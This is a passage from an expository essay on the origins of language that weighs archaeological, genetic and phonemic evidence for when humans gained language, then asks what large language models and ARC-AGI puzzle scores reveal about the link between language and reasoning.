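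Animals also share arbitrary customs. Van Leeuwen and colleagues describe Julie, a chimpanzee who began putting a blade of grass in her ear. Others in her group copied her and kept doing it after she died. Sperm whale clans identify themselves by patterns of clicks that differ from clan to clan. Neither species has language, so a group can have its own customs and signals without it. People across North Africa and the Levant made beads from the same few kinds of shell, which suggests that they cared what strangers thought of them. That would have been a good reason to talk, but the beads do not show what sort of grammar people used.

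### Painted caves in Spain and Indonesia

Cave paintings are hard to date directly, so researchers date the calcite that has grown over them. Calcite forms from water that contains a little uranium and almost no thorium. The uranium slowly decays into thorium, so the ratio between them gives the age of the calcite, which is a minimum age for the painting underneath.

In 2018 Dirk Hoffmann and his colleagues reported that paintings in three Spanish caves, including a hand stencil, were at least 64,800 years old. They attributed the paintings to Neanderthals, because nobody has found *Homo sapiens* in Spain that early. The inference is reasonable, though *On holes and strings* lists a Greek cave among the places *Homo sapiens* had reached more than 170,000 years ago.

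The dates are in dispute. If water washes uranium out of a crust, the crust looks older than it is. At Nerja, on the southern coast of Spain, the uranium method gave a minimum age of about 55,800 years for red paintings, while radiocarbon from the same calcite sample gave 27,500 to 33,800. The researchers there preferred the younger date, although radiocarbon dates can be too young because bacteria and handling add younger carbon. *The nature and chronology of human occupation at the Galerías Bajas* points out that the Nerja team dated only one sample by uranium, whereas at Ardales, one of the three caves in the 2018 study, researchers dated a series through the thickness of the crust. Leaking uranium would probably have scrambled the order of the ages in such a series. This makes the Ardales dates harder to dismiss than the Nerja one, but dating more of the Spanish paintings by both methods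 would help settle the dispute.

Even a secure date for the hand stencil would reveal little about Neanderthal syntax. Somebody certainly made it on purpose, by putting a hand on the wall and colouring the rock around it. But the stencil looks like a hand, so nobody needs a convention to recognise it. The dates matter more to saltationists such as Berwick and Chomsky, who took a burst of symbolic artifacts as a guide to when Merge appeared. If Neanderthals painted caves, either they had Merge too, or such artifacts are not a guide to it.

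In January 2026 researchers reported a still older minimum age, 67,800 years, for a hand stencil on Muna, an island off south-eastern Sulawesi in Indonesia. Scientific American's *Oldest cave art ever found discovered in Indonesia* mentions a second stencil nearby, from about 60,900 years ago. The ages for Spain and Sulawesi are both minimums, so they cannot show which place had paintings first.

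Someone narrowed the fingers of the older Muna stencil until they looked like claws. According to Live Science's *World's oldest known rock art predates modern humans' entrance into Europe*, this technique is known only from Sulawesi. The stencil is better evidence of a shared idea than a plain outline would be, because its maker changed the shape and others in the region did the same. Researchers attribute it to modern humans, although a stencil does not identify its maker's species.

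Sulawesi also has the oldest known picture that may tell a story, a scene at least 51,200 years old of human-like figures with a pig. A story about absent people and past events would be much stronger evidence of language than a bead is. But modern viewers infer the story from figures placed side by side, and the painters may have meant something else or nothing in particular.

### Glue

Some tools can be evidence of how their makers thought whether or not they had symbolic meaning. Around 70 ka, people at Sibudu Cave in South Africa fixed stone points to shafts with a glue of plant gum and ochre. When Lyn Wadley and her colleagues made this glue themselves, they had to keep adjusting the recipe, because natural gum and ochre vary, and dry it near a fire without letting it boil. They argued in 2009 that its original makers needed abstract thought and had to attend to several things at once.

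Neanderthals were making a sticky tar from birch bark by about 200 ka. In 2019 Patrick Schmidt and his colleagues showed that this tar collects on a stone beside burning bark, whereas archaeologists had assumed that making it required careful heating without air. In 2023 Schmidt's group analysed two lumps of Neanderthal tar from Königsaue in Germany and concluded that their makers had used a more elaborate underground method. How sophisticated a glue looks can therefore depend on which recipes modern experimenters have tried.

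Complicated glue is reasonable evidence of planning, but people with severe aphasia can still plan, so the link to language has to come from teaching. A novice cannot see why a batch failed, so a word for "too wet" would help, much as a name for the angle of a stone edge helped in the stone-flaking experiments. Most of the benefit in those experiments came from gestures, though. According to Stibbard-Hawkes, Wadley herself sees few skills from before 100 ka that people could not easily have learned by watching.

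### What modern foragers would leave behind

Symbolic objects are at best weak evidence for language, and their absence is even weaker evidence against it. The archaeologist Steven Mithen thought it unlikely that people would make art in perishable materials but never in bone or stone. Stibbard-Hawkes tested this idea against the belongings of three African peoples who lived mainly by hunting and gathering when ethnographers recorded them. All three peoples have fully recursive languages.

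He counted an object as symbolic if it was decorated, worn as an ornament, used for music or play, or otherwise not simply practical. He then asked which of these objects had a part that would last. The table leaves out objects with traded materials such as glass and iron, which early humans did not have.

| People | Kinds of object recorded | Symbolic kinds with a lasting part |
|---|---|---|
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 90 | 2: beads of bone and of ostrich eggshell |
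| Mbuti (Congo) | 97 | 1: a ritual horn, more often made of wood |
| G//ana (Botswana) | 69 | 4: three kinds of eggshell beadwork, and a rattle |

Archaeologists would probably not recognise the eggshell fragments from the rattle as human work. Without beads as well, the Hadza and G//ana would leave no symbolic evidence. Beads may not survive either, since the Hadza also made them from twigs and acacia pods, and the Mbuti use seeds. The Hadza no longer make eggshell beads, so a people can stop leaving this evidence without any change in their mental abilities.

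Tools for making things and preparing food were the most likely to contain a durable part. Archaeologists would therefore expect the oldest finds to be tools even if people had begun making ornaments and cutting tools at the same time.

These results show that a lack of lasting symbols from one people is very weak evidence that they had no language, though a lack across a whole continent is stronger evidence. If each of twenty peoples had an independent one-in-five chance of leaving lasting symbols, there would be only about a 1 per cent chance that none of them did. But the chances were not independent, because neighbours use the same materials and learn techniques from each other, and nobody can leave eggshell beads until someone works out how to drill and string them.

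### A revolution or a slow accumulation

The archaeologist Richard Klein has argued for decades that human behaviour changed suddenly about 50,000 years ago, most likely because a mutation reorganised the brain and made modern language possible. The palaeoanthropologist Ian Tattersall also proposes a late and sudden change, but he thinks the brain was ready for language when *Homo sapiens* first evolved and that people invented language much later. He once dated the invention to between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago and has since moved the date back to around 70,000.

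Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks (2000) replied in *The revolution that wasn't* that there seemed to have been a revolution largely because researchers had focused on Europe. Bone tools, pigments, long-distance exchange and decoration had all appeared in Africa tens of thousands of years earlier, at sites far apart in space and time. McBrearty and Brooks concluded that people had developed modern behaviour gradually in Africa and later carried it elsewhere.

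Later finds have mostly counted against Klein's account. He discounts ochre fragments and simple pierced shells, and accepts only unmistakable art and carefully shaped beads, which still become common only after about 50 ka. Even by this standard, the Sulawesi paintings conflict with his account, because if a mutation in Africa 50,000 years ago made art possible, its carriers could not already have been painting scenes in Indonesia 51,200 years ago. Klein could date the mutation earlier, but it would then no longer match the European record that suggested it. Tattersall's account is easier to reconcile with early finds because an invention can always have happened earlier, but this also makes it harder to test.

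McBrearty and Brooks were right that the pieces are old and scattered, and Stibbard-Hawkes reports that opinion has moved towards views like theirs. "Accumulation" fits less well, because the pieces did not build up steadily or in one species. The beads of El Mnasra appeared and disappeared, and Neanderthals used pigments by 250 to 200 ka. Anyone who argues for gradual change also has to explain why ornaments and art became much more common between 70 and 50 ka.

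Population size could explain the increase without any change in the brain. In the model of skill transmission by Enquist and colleagues, if each attempt to learn from an adult succeeds 40 per cent of the time, a skill dies out when children can learn from only two adults. When they can learn from three, it survives indefinitely, and about 44 per cent of people have it. Groups that grew a little or met more often could have retained many techniques that earlier groups repeatedly lost, and archaeologists would see an abrupt change.

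Klein and Teresa Steele used shellfish to test the population growth explanation in 2013. Where more people gather shellfish, fewer of the animals live long enough to grow large. The shells that people left on the South African coast in the Middle Stone Age are consistently larger than those from the Later Stone Age, nearly all of which date from the last 12,000 years or so. This suggests that few people lived there when someone engraved the Blombos ochre, so population growth does not seem to explain the earliest engravings and beads in South Africa. It could still explain the surge around 50 ka, but shells can't be used to test this because the sea has since covered the coast where people of that time gathered shellfish.

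## Dating language from population splits and language diversity

*Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population* (Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues, 2025) dates the capacity for language from living populations rather than from beads, engravings and paintings, which are a poor guide to when people first had language. All living populations have language and, as far as anyone knows, the same capacity for it. If that capacity had arisen after human populations began to separate, some should lack it or have something different in its place. Nobody has found such a population, so Miyagawa and colleagues conclude that the capacity already existed at the first separation, which they date to about 135 ka.

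Berwick and Chomsky's evidence for a shared capacity for language is that a baby from any population can learn any language. This is better evidence than the similarities in sounds, grammar and meanings among the world's 7,000 or so languages, which could also have come from generations of learners with similar habits.

The argument gives only the latest possible date for the language capacity. Every living population also walks upright, so the same reasoning shows that people walked upright by 135 ka, although upright walking began millions of years earlier. The capacity for language could have arisen just before the split or, as some of the evidence on Neanderthals suggests, more than half a million years ago. Miyagawa and colleagues agree that they cannot say when it first appeared.

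### Fifteen estimates of the first split

Geneticists broadly agree that the earliest population split still detectable in living people separated the ancestors of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa from the ancestors of everyone else. "Khoisan" is a loose term for peoples such as the Nama and the Juǀ'hoan, whose languages use many click sounds and do not belong to the Bantu family. Miyagawa and colleagues found 15 studies, published between 2007 and 2023, that estimate the date of this split. Nine used whole genomes, three used the Y chromosome, which passes from father to son, and three used mitochondrial DNA, which passes from a mother to her children. The table gives the median of the studies' older limits, the median of their younger limits, and the midpoint between the two, in ka.

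| DNA used | Older limit | Younger limit | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole genomes | 162 | 108 | 135 |
| Y chromosome | 156 | 120 | 138 |
| Mitochondrial DNA | 130 | 90 | 110 |

They settled on 135 ka, give or take 20,000 years.

Some of the dates behind these medians look too recent. Miyagawa and colleagues take 120 to 100 ka from *African evolutionary history inferred from whole genome sequence data* (2019), but in that study this is when the San, a Khoisan people, separated from other hunter-gatherers in central and eastern Africa. The San had already separated substantially from most other Africans by 160 ka, so the older date should count as the first split. Pakendorf and Stoneking (2020), in *The genomic prehistory of peoples speaking Khoisan languages*, reviewed four of the nine whole-genome studies and put the first split at 160 to 300 ka. Miyagawa and colleagues also leave a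 2017 study with a date of 350 to 260 ka out of their 15 studies, though they cite it elsewhere in their paper. The studies are not independent either, since several include some of the same Khoisan individuals.

### Why the dates disagree

Geneticists use the number of differences between people's DNA to estimate when their populations separated. For *Homo sapiens-specific evolution unveiled by ancient southern African genomes* (2025), Jakobsson, Bernhardsson and colleagues sequenced the DNA of 28 people who lived in southern Africa between 10,200 and 150 years ago. On average, the DNA of ancient southern Africans differed from that of ancient people elsewhere at 1.02 of every 1,000 letters. At the mutation rate and generation length Jakobsson and colleagues use, this many differences take about a million years to build up.

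Most of that million years passed before the populations split, while differences were already building up among people in the ancestral population. To date the split, geneticists have to subtract those earlier differences, which they cannot measure directly. In a rough calculation, the split happened about 300,000 years ago if two people in the ancestral population differed at 0.72 DNA letters per 1,000, and about 140,000 years ago if they differed at 0.88.

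Jakobsson and colleagues date the split to between 310 and 240 ka. In *A weakly structured stem for human origins in Africa* (2023), Ragsdale, Weaver and colleagues date it to between 135 and 110 ka, using 290 genomes, 44 of them newly sequenced from the Nama. They argue that the older dates come from models that treat our ancestors as one evenly mixed population of constant size. If our ancestors lived in several partly separate groups, they would have differed more from each other, so the split would have to be more recent.

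Other errors make dates too young. When Ragsdale and colleagues tested a common method on simulated data, it dated a split between two African populations to about 15 ka instead of the true 60 ka. Several of the 15 pooled studies used related methods. *Estimating divergence times from DNA sequences* reports that all present-day Khoisan groups in its data have some Eurasian or eastern African ancestry, which affects estimates of the deepest split. Estimates based on the DNA of a boy who lived at Ballito Bay in South Africa about 2,000 years ago, before this mixing, are older.

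Geneticists still disagree about when the split happened. If it happened around 300 ka, the argument still holds and implies that the capacity for language is at least that old. If it happened at 110 ka, the argument is not evidence that anyone had the capacity at 135 ka.

### Populations that kept exchanging genes

There may never have been a single clean split. In the models that best fit Ragsdale and colleagues' data, two or more ancestral populations in Africa exchanged migrants over hundreds of thousands of years. In one model, a population that the researchers tentatively place in western or central Africa contributed 70 per cent of the ancestry of the Nama's forebears about 119 ka, and a southern population contributed the rest. The first population also contributed half the ancestry of other Africans about 98 ka, and an eastern population contributed the other half.

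Under this history, language need not have been universal before living populations began to separate. If only the western population had the capacity for language, the ancestors of everyone alive would have received the genes for it along with half or more of their ancestry, and natural selection could have made those genes universal later. The splits are then evidence only that at least one ancestral population had the capacity.

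Other work also points to several ancestral populations. Cousins, Scally and Durbin (2025), in *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure*, infer that two populations separated about 1.5 million years ago and merged about 300,000 years ago, contributing roughly 80 and 20 per cent of the ancestry of all modern humans. *Did Our Species Evolve in Subdivided Populations across Africa* also argues for several populations, based on the varied fossils and tools found across the continent, though *Pan‐Africanism vs. single‐origin of Homo sapiens* notes that several models remain possible.

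A variant that mattered for language could also have crossed between populations after they separated, even if migration was too weak to change the rest of the genome much. In one model by Ragsdale and colleagues, about 4 in every 100,000 gene copies among the Nama's ancestors came from the ancestors of eastern Africans in each generation. In a population of 10,000, that is slightly less than one new copy of each gene per generation. If a variant gave its carriers 5 per cent more children, a standard approximation gives each arriving copy about a one in ten chance of spreading to everyone, and the model of de Boer and colleagues gives about half that. Once the variant was common among eastern Africans, a copy that went on to spread to everyone would arrive within about 12 generations on average, or some 350 years, and within about 25 generations at the lower chance.

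The ancient genomes are evidence against a late crossing into southern Africa. In the sample of Jakobsson and colleagues, nobody who lived there before about 1,400 years ago has detectable ancestry from elsewhere. The ancient southern Africans are also about equally related to eastern and western Africans. Migrants from either group would have made them more closely related to that group, but migrants who arrived before the two groups separated would not have had this effect. Jakobsson and colleagues date that separation to between 200 and 150 ka, and Ragsdale and colleagues date it to 60 ka. A variant could therefore have reached southern Africa after the first split, though how long after depends on which date is right.

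The southern African genomes also help rule out candidate genes. One candidate is the change in TKTL1, a gene that researchers have linked to the growth of the frontal lobe. The older version, which Neanderthals had, is very rare worldwide but makes up 32 per cent of the copies among living Khoisan people. The gene is on the X chromosome, and men have only one X chromosome, so about a third of Khoisan men must have only the older version. They have full language, so the change cannot be necessary for it. Jakobsson and colleagues also examined 106 protein changes that seemed universal in a worldwide sample of 208 people, and found that about one in eight varied among seven ancient southern Africans.

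### Language as a trigger

In the same paper, Miyagawa and colleagues also propose that language triggered the widespread appearance of modern behaviour around 100 ka. They suggest that between 135 and 100 ka, language organised scattered habits, such as using pigment and wearing shells, into regular customs.

The population splits do not support this proposal. Since 135 ka is only the latest possible date for the capacity, the gap between the capacity and these customs could be 35,000 years or 400,000. If the split happened around 300 ka, people had the capacity for at least 200,000 years before the customs became common, and something else would have to explain the timing. Miyagawa and colleagues also suggest that language may only have sped up and consolidated changes that had already begun. This is more plausible, but it is hard to test because it fits almost any pace of change.

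The capacity for language may be older than its use in conversation. In MIT News' *When did human language emerge?* (2025), Miyagawa guesses that language began as a private system of thought before 135,000 years ago and became a means of communication relatively quickly. *No Country for Oldowan Men* (2019) describes a bolder version, in which the shared ancestors of the San and everyone else could build recursive structures but may not yet have been able to express them. Every Khoisan group uses clicks, which would make sense if the southern population developed its own way of speaking after the split.

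But then people on both sides of the split would have had to develop speech or signs separately, or learn them from each other. The deaf children of Managua show that a group can develop signs on its own, but they did it so quickly that it is hard to see why nobody had done it before the split.

### The same argument applied to music

Bellmann, Witt and Hoeschele (2026) apply this reasoning to music in *Musical capacity was present in Homo sapiens 135 thousand years ago*. People everywhere use distinct pitches, arrange them in scales and move together to a beat. Khoisan music has these features too, so Bellmann and colleagues conclude that the full capacity for music existed by about 135 ka. The oldest known bone flutes date only to about 40 ka.

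The conclusion is reasonable, and the same reasoning applies to laughter, weeping or any other universal trait. Bellmann and colleagues acknowledge that split times give a baseline for the mental abilities our species shares, rather than a date for genes specific to one ability. So the 135 ka date gives no reason to attribute the changes around 100 ka to language rather than to music or something else people already shared.

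Bellmann and colleagues also say that finding a long-separated population that lacks one of the building blocks of music and cannot acquire it would count against their date. The same test applies to language, so the Pirahã would refute the argument only if their children could not learn what their language lacks.

### Whether all languages are related

Miyagawa told MIT News that "all languages are related". That may well be true if he means that people everywhere build languages with the same mental abilities. But historical linguists call languages related only if they descend from a common ancestor, and nobody has shown that all languages do. Nicaraguan Sign Language is a counterexample, because it grew out of children's home signs, not an older language.

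Linguists usually show that languages are related by finding regular correspondences between them. English often has "f" where Latin has "p", as in "father" and "pater" or "fish" and "piscis". This method fails when too few inherited words remain. *Dating the Origin of Language Using Phonemic Diversity* (Perreault and Mathew, 2012) gives an average half-life of about 2,530 years for words in Indo-European languages, meaning that a word has an even chance of being replaced in that time. Some common words have half-lives of more than 10,000 years. But if a word has a half-life of 10,000 years, the chance that two languages both keep it for 135,000 years is about 1 in 130 million.

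A people's language can have a very different history from their genes, which limits how well population splits can date language. In southern Africa, linguists once grouped the click languages into one Khoisan family, but specialists now recognise three: Kx'a, Tuu and Khoe-Kwadi. *Tracing contact and migration in pre-Bantu Southern Africa through lexical borrowing* reports that nobody has shown by the comparative method that the three share an ancestor. Herders from eastern Africa probably brought the Khoe-Kwadi languages to the region within the last few thousand years. *Language*, a 2023 review, reports that about a fifth of comparisons between language families and populations show a mismatch.

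None of this undermines the argument from population splits, which depends only on a shared capacity for language. But it means that people could have had that capacity at 135 ka even if no language spoken today descends from one spoken then.

### Counting sounds

Because words change too quickly, some researchers have tried to date language using phonemes, the sounds that distinguish one word from another. In 2011 the psychologist Quentin Atkinson compared 504 languages. *Can a linguistic serial founder effect originating in Africa explain the worldwide* (Fort and Pérez-Losada, 2016) describes and re-examines his study. African languages tend to have many phonemes, and languages in South America and Oceania, the last regions people settled, tend to have few.

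Atkinson attributed the decline in phoneme diversity with distance from Africa to a serial founder effect. When a small group leaves a population, it takes only some of the population's genetic variants, so variety falls each time a group settles new land. He proposed that languages lost phonemes in the same way when people spread from Africa about 70 ka, and he located the origin of language in Africa because an African origin fitted the trend best. His method uses distance in place of time. Even if it works, it shows only that people had languages with many phonemes before they left Africa, and the date of that departure comes from archaeology and genetics.

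The analogy with genes is weak. Fifty migrants cannot carry every genetic variant in a large population, but each of them uses all the phonemes of their language. Languages must therefore lose phonemes in some other way, perhaps because learners in small communities copy them imperfectly. The trend is also weak. Using more exact phoneme counts for 366 of the languages, Fort and Pérez-Losada found a correlation of −0.31 between distance and number of phonemes, so distance accounts for about a tenth of the variation. The number of phonemes falls by about five for every 10,000 kilometres, but ranges from 11 to 141 among languages today.

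Fort and Pérez-Losada reproduced the trend in a simulation by assuming that languages gain phonemes over time, gain them faster in dense populations, and had few before people left Africa. Pérez-Losada and Fort (2018), in *A serial founder effect model of phonemic diversity*, then reproduced it by assuming that languages in sparse populations lose phonemes. Since either gains or losses can produce the trend, we cannot use it to work out how fast phonemes accumulate, which we would need to know to date language.

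Perreault and Mathew used a natural experiment to estimate how fast languages gain phonemes. People settled mainland Southeast Asia and the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, at about the same time, between 65 and 45 ka. The mainland population grew large, while the islanders remained few and isolated. Perreault and Mathew assumed that the number of phonemes on the islands had stayed the same. Great Andamanese has 24 phonemes, and 20 mainland languages average 41, so the mainland languages would have gained about 17, or one every 2,600 to 3,800 years.

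They then estimated how long African languages would have needed to reach their present number of phonemes at this rate. Five African languages with clicks have an average of 71 phonemes. If the first languages had 11 phonemes, the smallest number known today, the increase took between 159,000 and 232,000 years. If they had 29, the median in a worldwide sample, it took between 112,000 and 163,000 years. In a version of the model where languages with more phonemes gain them faster, the estimate can be as low as 75,000 years.

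These figures depend heavily on a few languages. The African average includes !Xun, which has 141 phonemes. Without it, the average falls to 54, and the estimate drops from 159,000–232,000 years to 112,000–162,000. The starting point for Southeast Asia comes from a single Andamanese language. Contact can also add sounds much faster than the steady rate, and some Bantu languages have borrowed words with clicks from their neighbours. Perreault and Mathew acknowledge that many linguists reject the loss of phonemes through founder effects and that their own rate comes from one case. Their range includes 135,000 years ago, but it is too wide to count as independent support for that date.

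The table lists the dates from each approach. Jakobsson and Ragsdale and their colleagues did not set out to date language, so the dates in their rows come from applying the reasoning of Miyagawa and colleagues to their results.

| Source | Date (ka) | What it bounds | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miyagawa and colleagues | About 135 | Latest date for the language capacity | The capacity did not spread between populations after the first split |
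| Jakobsson and colleagues | 310 to 240 | Latest date for the language capacity | Southern Africans were isolated from the time of the split |
| Ragsdale and colleagues | 135 to 110 | Latest date by which at least one ancestral population had the capacity | Later migration did not carry the capacity between populations |
| Atkinson | About 70 | Latest date for languages with many phonemes | Small migrating groups lost phonemes |
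| Perreault and Mathew | 232 to 75 | Latest date for the first spoken languages | Languages gain phonemes at the rate estimated for Southeast Asia |

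## What large language models show about language and thought

All living human populations have both language and the ability to reason, so comparing them cannot separate the two. Large language models (LLMs) offer a different comparison because they learned language without sharing our ancestry. An LLM is a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting a very large set of numbers. Engineers first train it to predict the next word or part of a word in a text, and each error leads to a small adjustment. They usually then train it further on other objectives.

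The theories about early humans lead to different expectations for such a system. If syntax is what lets a mind join concepts into new thoughts, as Berwick and Chomsky hold, a system that masters syntax might also gain a good deal of reasoning ability. If language is mainly a tool for communication, as Fedorenko and colleagues conclude, a system could write well and reason badly. Its abilities would then be the reverse of those of S.A., the man with severe aphasia who could calculate but could not tell from a sentence who had killed the lion.

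### Fluent models that reasoned badly

Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, distinguish two kinds of linguistic competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as knowing that "blick" could be an English word but "bnick" could not. Functional competence is the ability to use language to get things done, which also requires reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. They base the distinction on evidence that the human brain handles language and reasoning in separate areas.

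LLMs acquired formal competence early. They choose the right verb in "the keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet are on the table", although six words separate "keys" from "are". They can also do this in nonsensical sentences, where they cannot rely on which words usually occur together. One test contains pairs such as "the truck has clearly tipped over" and "the truck has ever tipped over", of which only the first is grammatical. A model trained on about as many words as a child might hear chose the grammatical sentence 86 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for people.

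The same models did much worse at functional tasks. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could add two-digit numbers but was unreliable with three digits. Some models followed "Arthur doesn't own a dog" with "The dog is brown". Models that seemed to understand false beliefs scored below chance when researchers changed the story so that someone told the character where the hidden object was. Models could recognise the pattern in "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" but had trouble inferring that better syntax would mean better semantics.

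Mahowald and colleagues concluded that predicting words teaches form but does not necessarily teach function. This was a fair description of models up to GPT-4, but it no longer describes the leading ones. Even then, they thought LLMs might learn much of how to reason from text, though the models would probably need separate components for language and reasoning, as the brain has.

*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects to basing the distinction on the adult brain, because separate areas for language and thought in adults do not show that the two develop separately. Lupyan and colleagues object similarly to the evidence from aphasia. The paper's objection does not affect the observation that the models wrote grammatical English but made elementary mistakes in reasoning.

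### From 3 to 95 per cent on abstract puzzles

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles that test reasoning with hardly any language. A solver sees a few pairs of small coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The rule might be to complete a pattern, or to move objects as if they were falling. Rules change from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising them is of little use. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the ARC-AGI tests as a measure of how well a system generalises from a few examples to unfamiliar tasks. People can solve every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle without prior training.

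In May 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0 per cent. ARC Prize, which runs the test, published the later scores in the table in its *Results* and its review of 2025.

| Date | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3.0 per cent |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6 per cent |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5 per cent |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0 per cent |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8 per cent |

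The rise in scores shows that systems of this kind can reason about unfamiliar problems, despite their early failures, but it is poor evidence that learning language gave them this ability. Their formal competence had levelled off at a high standard years before, and o3 already wrote fluent English when it scored 3.0 per cent, so something other than better grammar must account for most of the improvement.

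### What else changed

Many things changed at once between the models in the table. OpenAI had already trained o3 with reinforcement learning, in which engineers give a model problems and adjust it so that the steps that led to a correct answer become more likely. Even the lowest score in the table therefore does not measure what a model learns from text alone. Later models also trained on problems, often had access to images and large amounts of computer code, and could do far more computation before answering.

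Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a newer test that uses interactive games instead of grids, can depend heavily on computation and set-up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that one version of GPT-6 scored 17.5 per cent at a low reasoning setting and 62.7 per cent at the maximum. More computation did not always help, since the model scored 35.2 per cent with reasoning set to "none". In the standard test, the model could keep only its own notes from one move to the next. When the testers also preserved its hidden reasoning, its best score rose to 99.9 per cent.

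GPT-6 Astra wrote its notes in a compact shorthand that it made up for each game, listing objects, positions and the order of planned moves. Like the written digits that helped S.A., who had trouble with number words, these symbols helped to keep track of a problem and did not need the grammar of English. The shorthand is not evidence that a mind without language could invent symbols, because the model had already learned from enormous amounts of human writing.

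Developers can also train models for a particular kind of test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, beating the previous record of 7.8. Anthropic developed the model after the format of the games became public, and training on similar games could plausibly explain the gain, though this is unconfirmed. On a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, and it did worse on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way.

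Solving grid puzzles may not require language. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a small network that the technology company trained from scratch on ARC puzzles, without the usual internet text. The company reports that the network solved about 76 per cent of a public set from ARC-AGI-1, but it solved only about 17 per cent of the puzzles in the harder ARC-AGI-2. Broad training may therefore help with harder puzzles, although the leading models are also vastly larger. The ARC-AGI-1 result fits the finding that people with severe aphasia can still complete patterns of shapes.

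### A cleaner test

To test whether learning language leads to reasoning, researchers would need to train several models that have the same design and size and differ only in their training material. One could learn from ordinary text. Another could learn from the same text with the words of each sentence in random order, which would keep the vocabulary and topics but remove the syntax. A third could learn from material without language, such as images or records of games. None would receive reinforcement learning on problems. Researchers would then give all the models the same new puzzles, in an unpublished format, and allow the same amount of computation per answer.

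If the first model did much better than the second, syntax, or what people can express only with syntax, would have contributed to reasoning. If both did equally well, the benefit would have come from something else in the text. Mahowald and colleagues add that researchers need to know exactly what a model was trained on, because a model can score well from memory if the test was in its training data. This rules out most commercial models, whose developers keep the training data secret.

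### Inborn grammar and impossible languages

LLMs have also reopened the dispute over inborn grammar. Chomsky and others long argued that children hear too little evidence to work out the grammar of their language from patterns alone, so they must be born with some of it. The psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued in 2023 that LLMs refute this approach because they learn grammar that nobody built in. Cuskley, Woods and Flaherty (2024) agree in *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* that LLMs contradict the claim that learning anything like a language requires some ability specific to language.

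Most LLMs learn from vastly more words than a child hears, which weakens Piantadosi's argument. This objection applies less to the model that scored 86 per cent on grammatical pairs, which came from BabyLM, a competition that limits entrants to 10 million or 100 million words. The larger figure is roughly what a ten-year-old has heard. However, children learn to produce and understand sentences, as well as tell good ones from bad, long before the age of ten.

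Chomsky and his supporters reply that an LLM would learn an impossible language, meaning one that no child could acquire in the normal way, as easily as a possible one. The usual examples have rules that count words, because grammatical rules in known human languages refer to phrases. If LLMs learn both kinds of language equally easily, their learning cannot explain why human languages are all of one kind.

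Kallini and colleagues tested this reply in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They made artificial languages by altering English text. In some, the words of each sentence were in random order. In another, a verb's ending came four words after the verb, so "she walks to the old market" became something like "she walk to the old market -s". They trained several copies of GPT-2, an early LLM, from scratch on each language. The models learned the shuffled languages much less well than English. They learned the four-word rule better, but still less well than a rule that put the ending straight after the verb.

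This result is evidence against the claim that LLMs learn everything equally easily, at least for GPT-2 and languages derived from English. The linguist Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that the experiment did not compare the counting rule with a rule about phrases. The other rule, which puts the ending straight after the verb, also specifies a position in a string of words, so the models may have learned it more easily because the distance was shorter. A fairer comparison might use a rule that puts the ending after the whole verb phrase, however long that is.

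Also in 2025, Xiulin Yang and colleagues extended the method to twelve languages from four families. GPT-2 mostly learned the real languages more easily than the impossible ones. But it did not distinguish word orders that occur in real languages from orders that no known language uses, as long as the words of a phrase stayed together. The model's biases thus resembled human ones in some ways but were weaker.

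Weak preferences can add up over generations of learners, so preferences only as strong as GPT-2's might be enough to remove rules that count words from human languages. An inborn grammar is therefore not the only possible explanation for why languages lack such rules, but people may still have one, since children could have preferences that GPT-2 does not.

### From models to early humans

Cuskley and colleagues think that LLMs by themselves reveal very little about how language evolved. They apply the biologist Niko Tinbergen's four questions about animal behaviour: how it develops in an individual, how it works, how it evolved and what it is for. LLMs resemble people only in what they do with language, and only in part. Cuskley and colleagues compare studying LLMs to learn about human language with studying a Cessna aeroplane to learn how birds fly. Feathers probably first served to keep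 animals warm, which nobody would discover by examining an aeroplane.

They are right about history, but they go too far when they say that LLMs cannot contribute to the debate about what is inborn. One of the main arguments for an inborn grammar was that no general learner could acquire grammar from examples. A machine can refute that argument by learning grammar from examples, whether or not it learns as children do, though this would not show which method children use.

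Cuskley and colleagues also deny that LLMs have meaning in the human sense. They imagine someone who can pronounce Spanish without understanding it and who answers questions by reading definitions aloud from a dictionary. A Spanish speaker would find the answers meaningful, although the person reading them would not understand them. The comparison is reasonable for a system that only recombines familiar text, but less convincing for models that solve new grid puzzles, because no dictionary contains the answers. However, solving a puzzle does not show that a model knows what a lion is.

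LLMs learn languages that already exist, which is the more serious limitation for studying the origin of language. The deaf children of Managua arrived at school without a shared language and developed one, whereas an LLM is trained on an immense amount of writing by people who have had full language all their lives. Cuskley and colleagues point out that only a little over half of the world's 7,168 living languages have a writing system, and no sign language has a widely used written form. The training text therefore leaves out the languages that provide the best evidence of how grammar forms.

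Text also contains the results of human thought, including number systems, proofs, plans and arguments about what other people believe, all worked out over thousands of years. Mahowald and colleagues note that people put much of their knowledge and reasoning into words, so a model can learn from text about things other than language. The first people with syntax had no such record to learn from. If a model trained only on text learned to reason well, it would show how much human thinking language can preserve and pass on. This would fit the view that language mattered because it allowed knowledge to accumulate, but would do little to support the idea that syntax gave one person new powers of thought.

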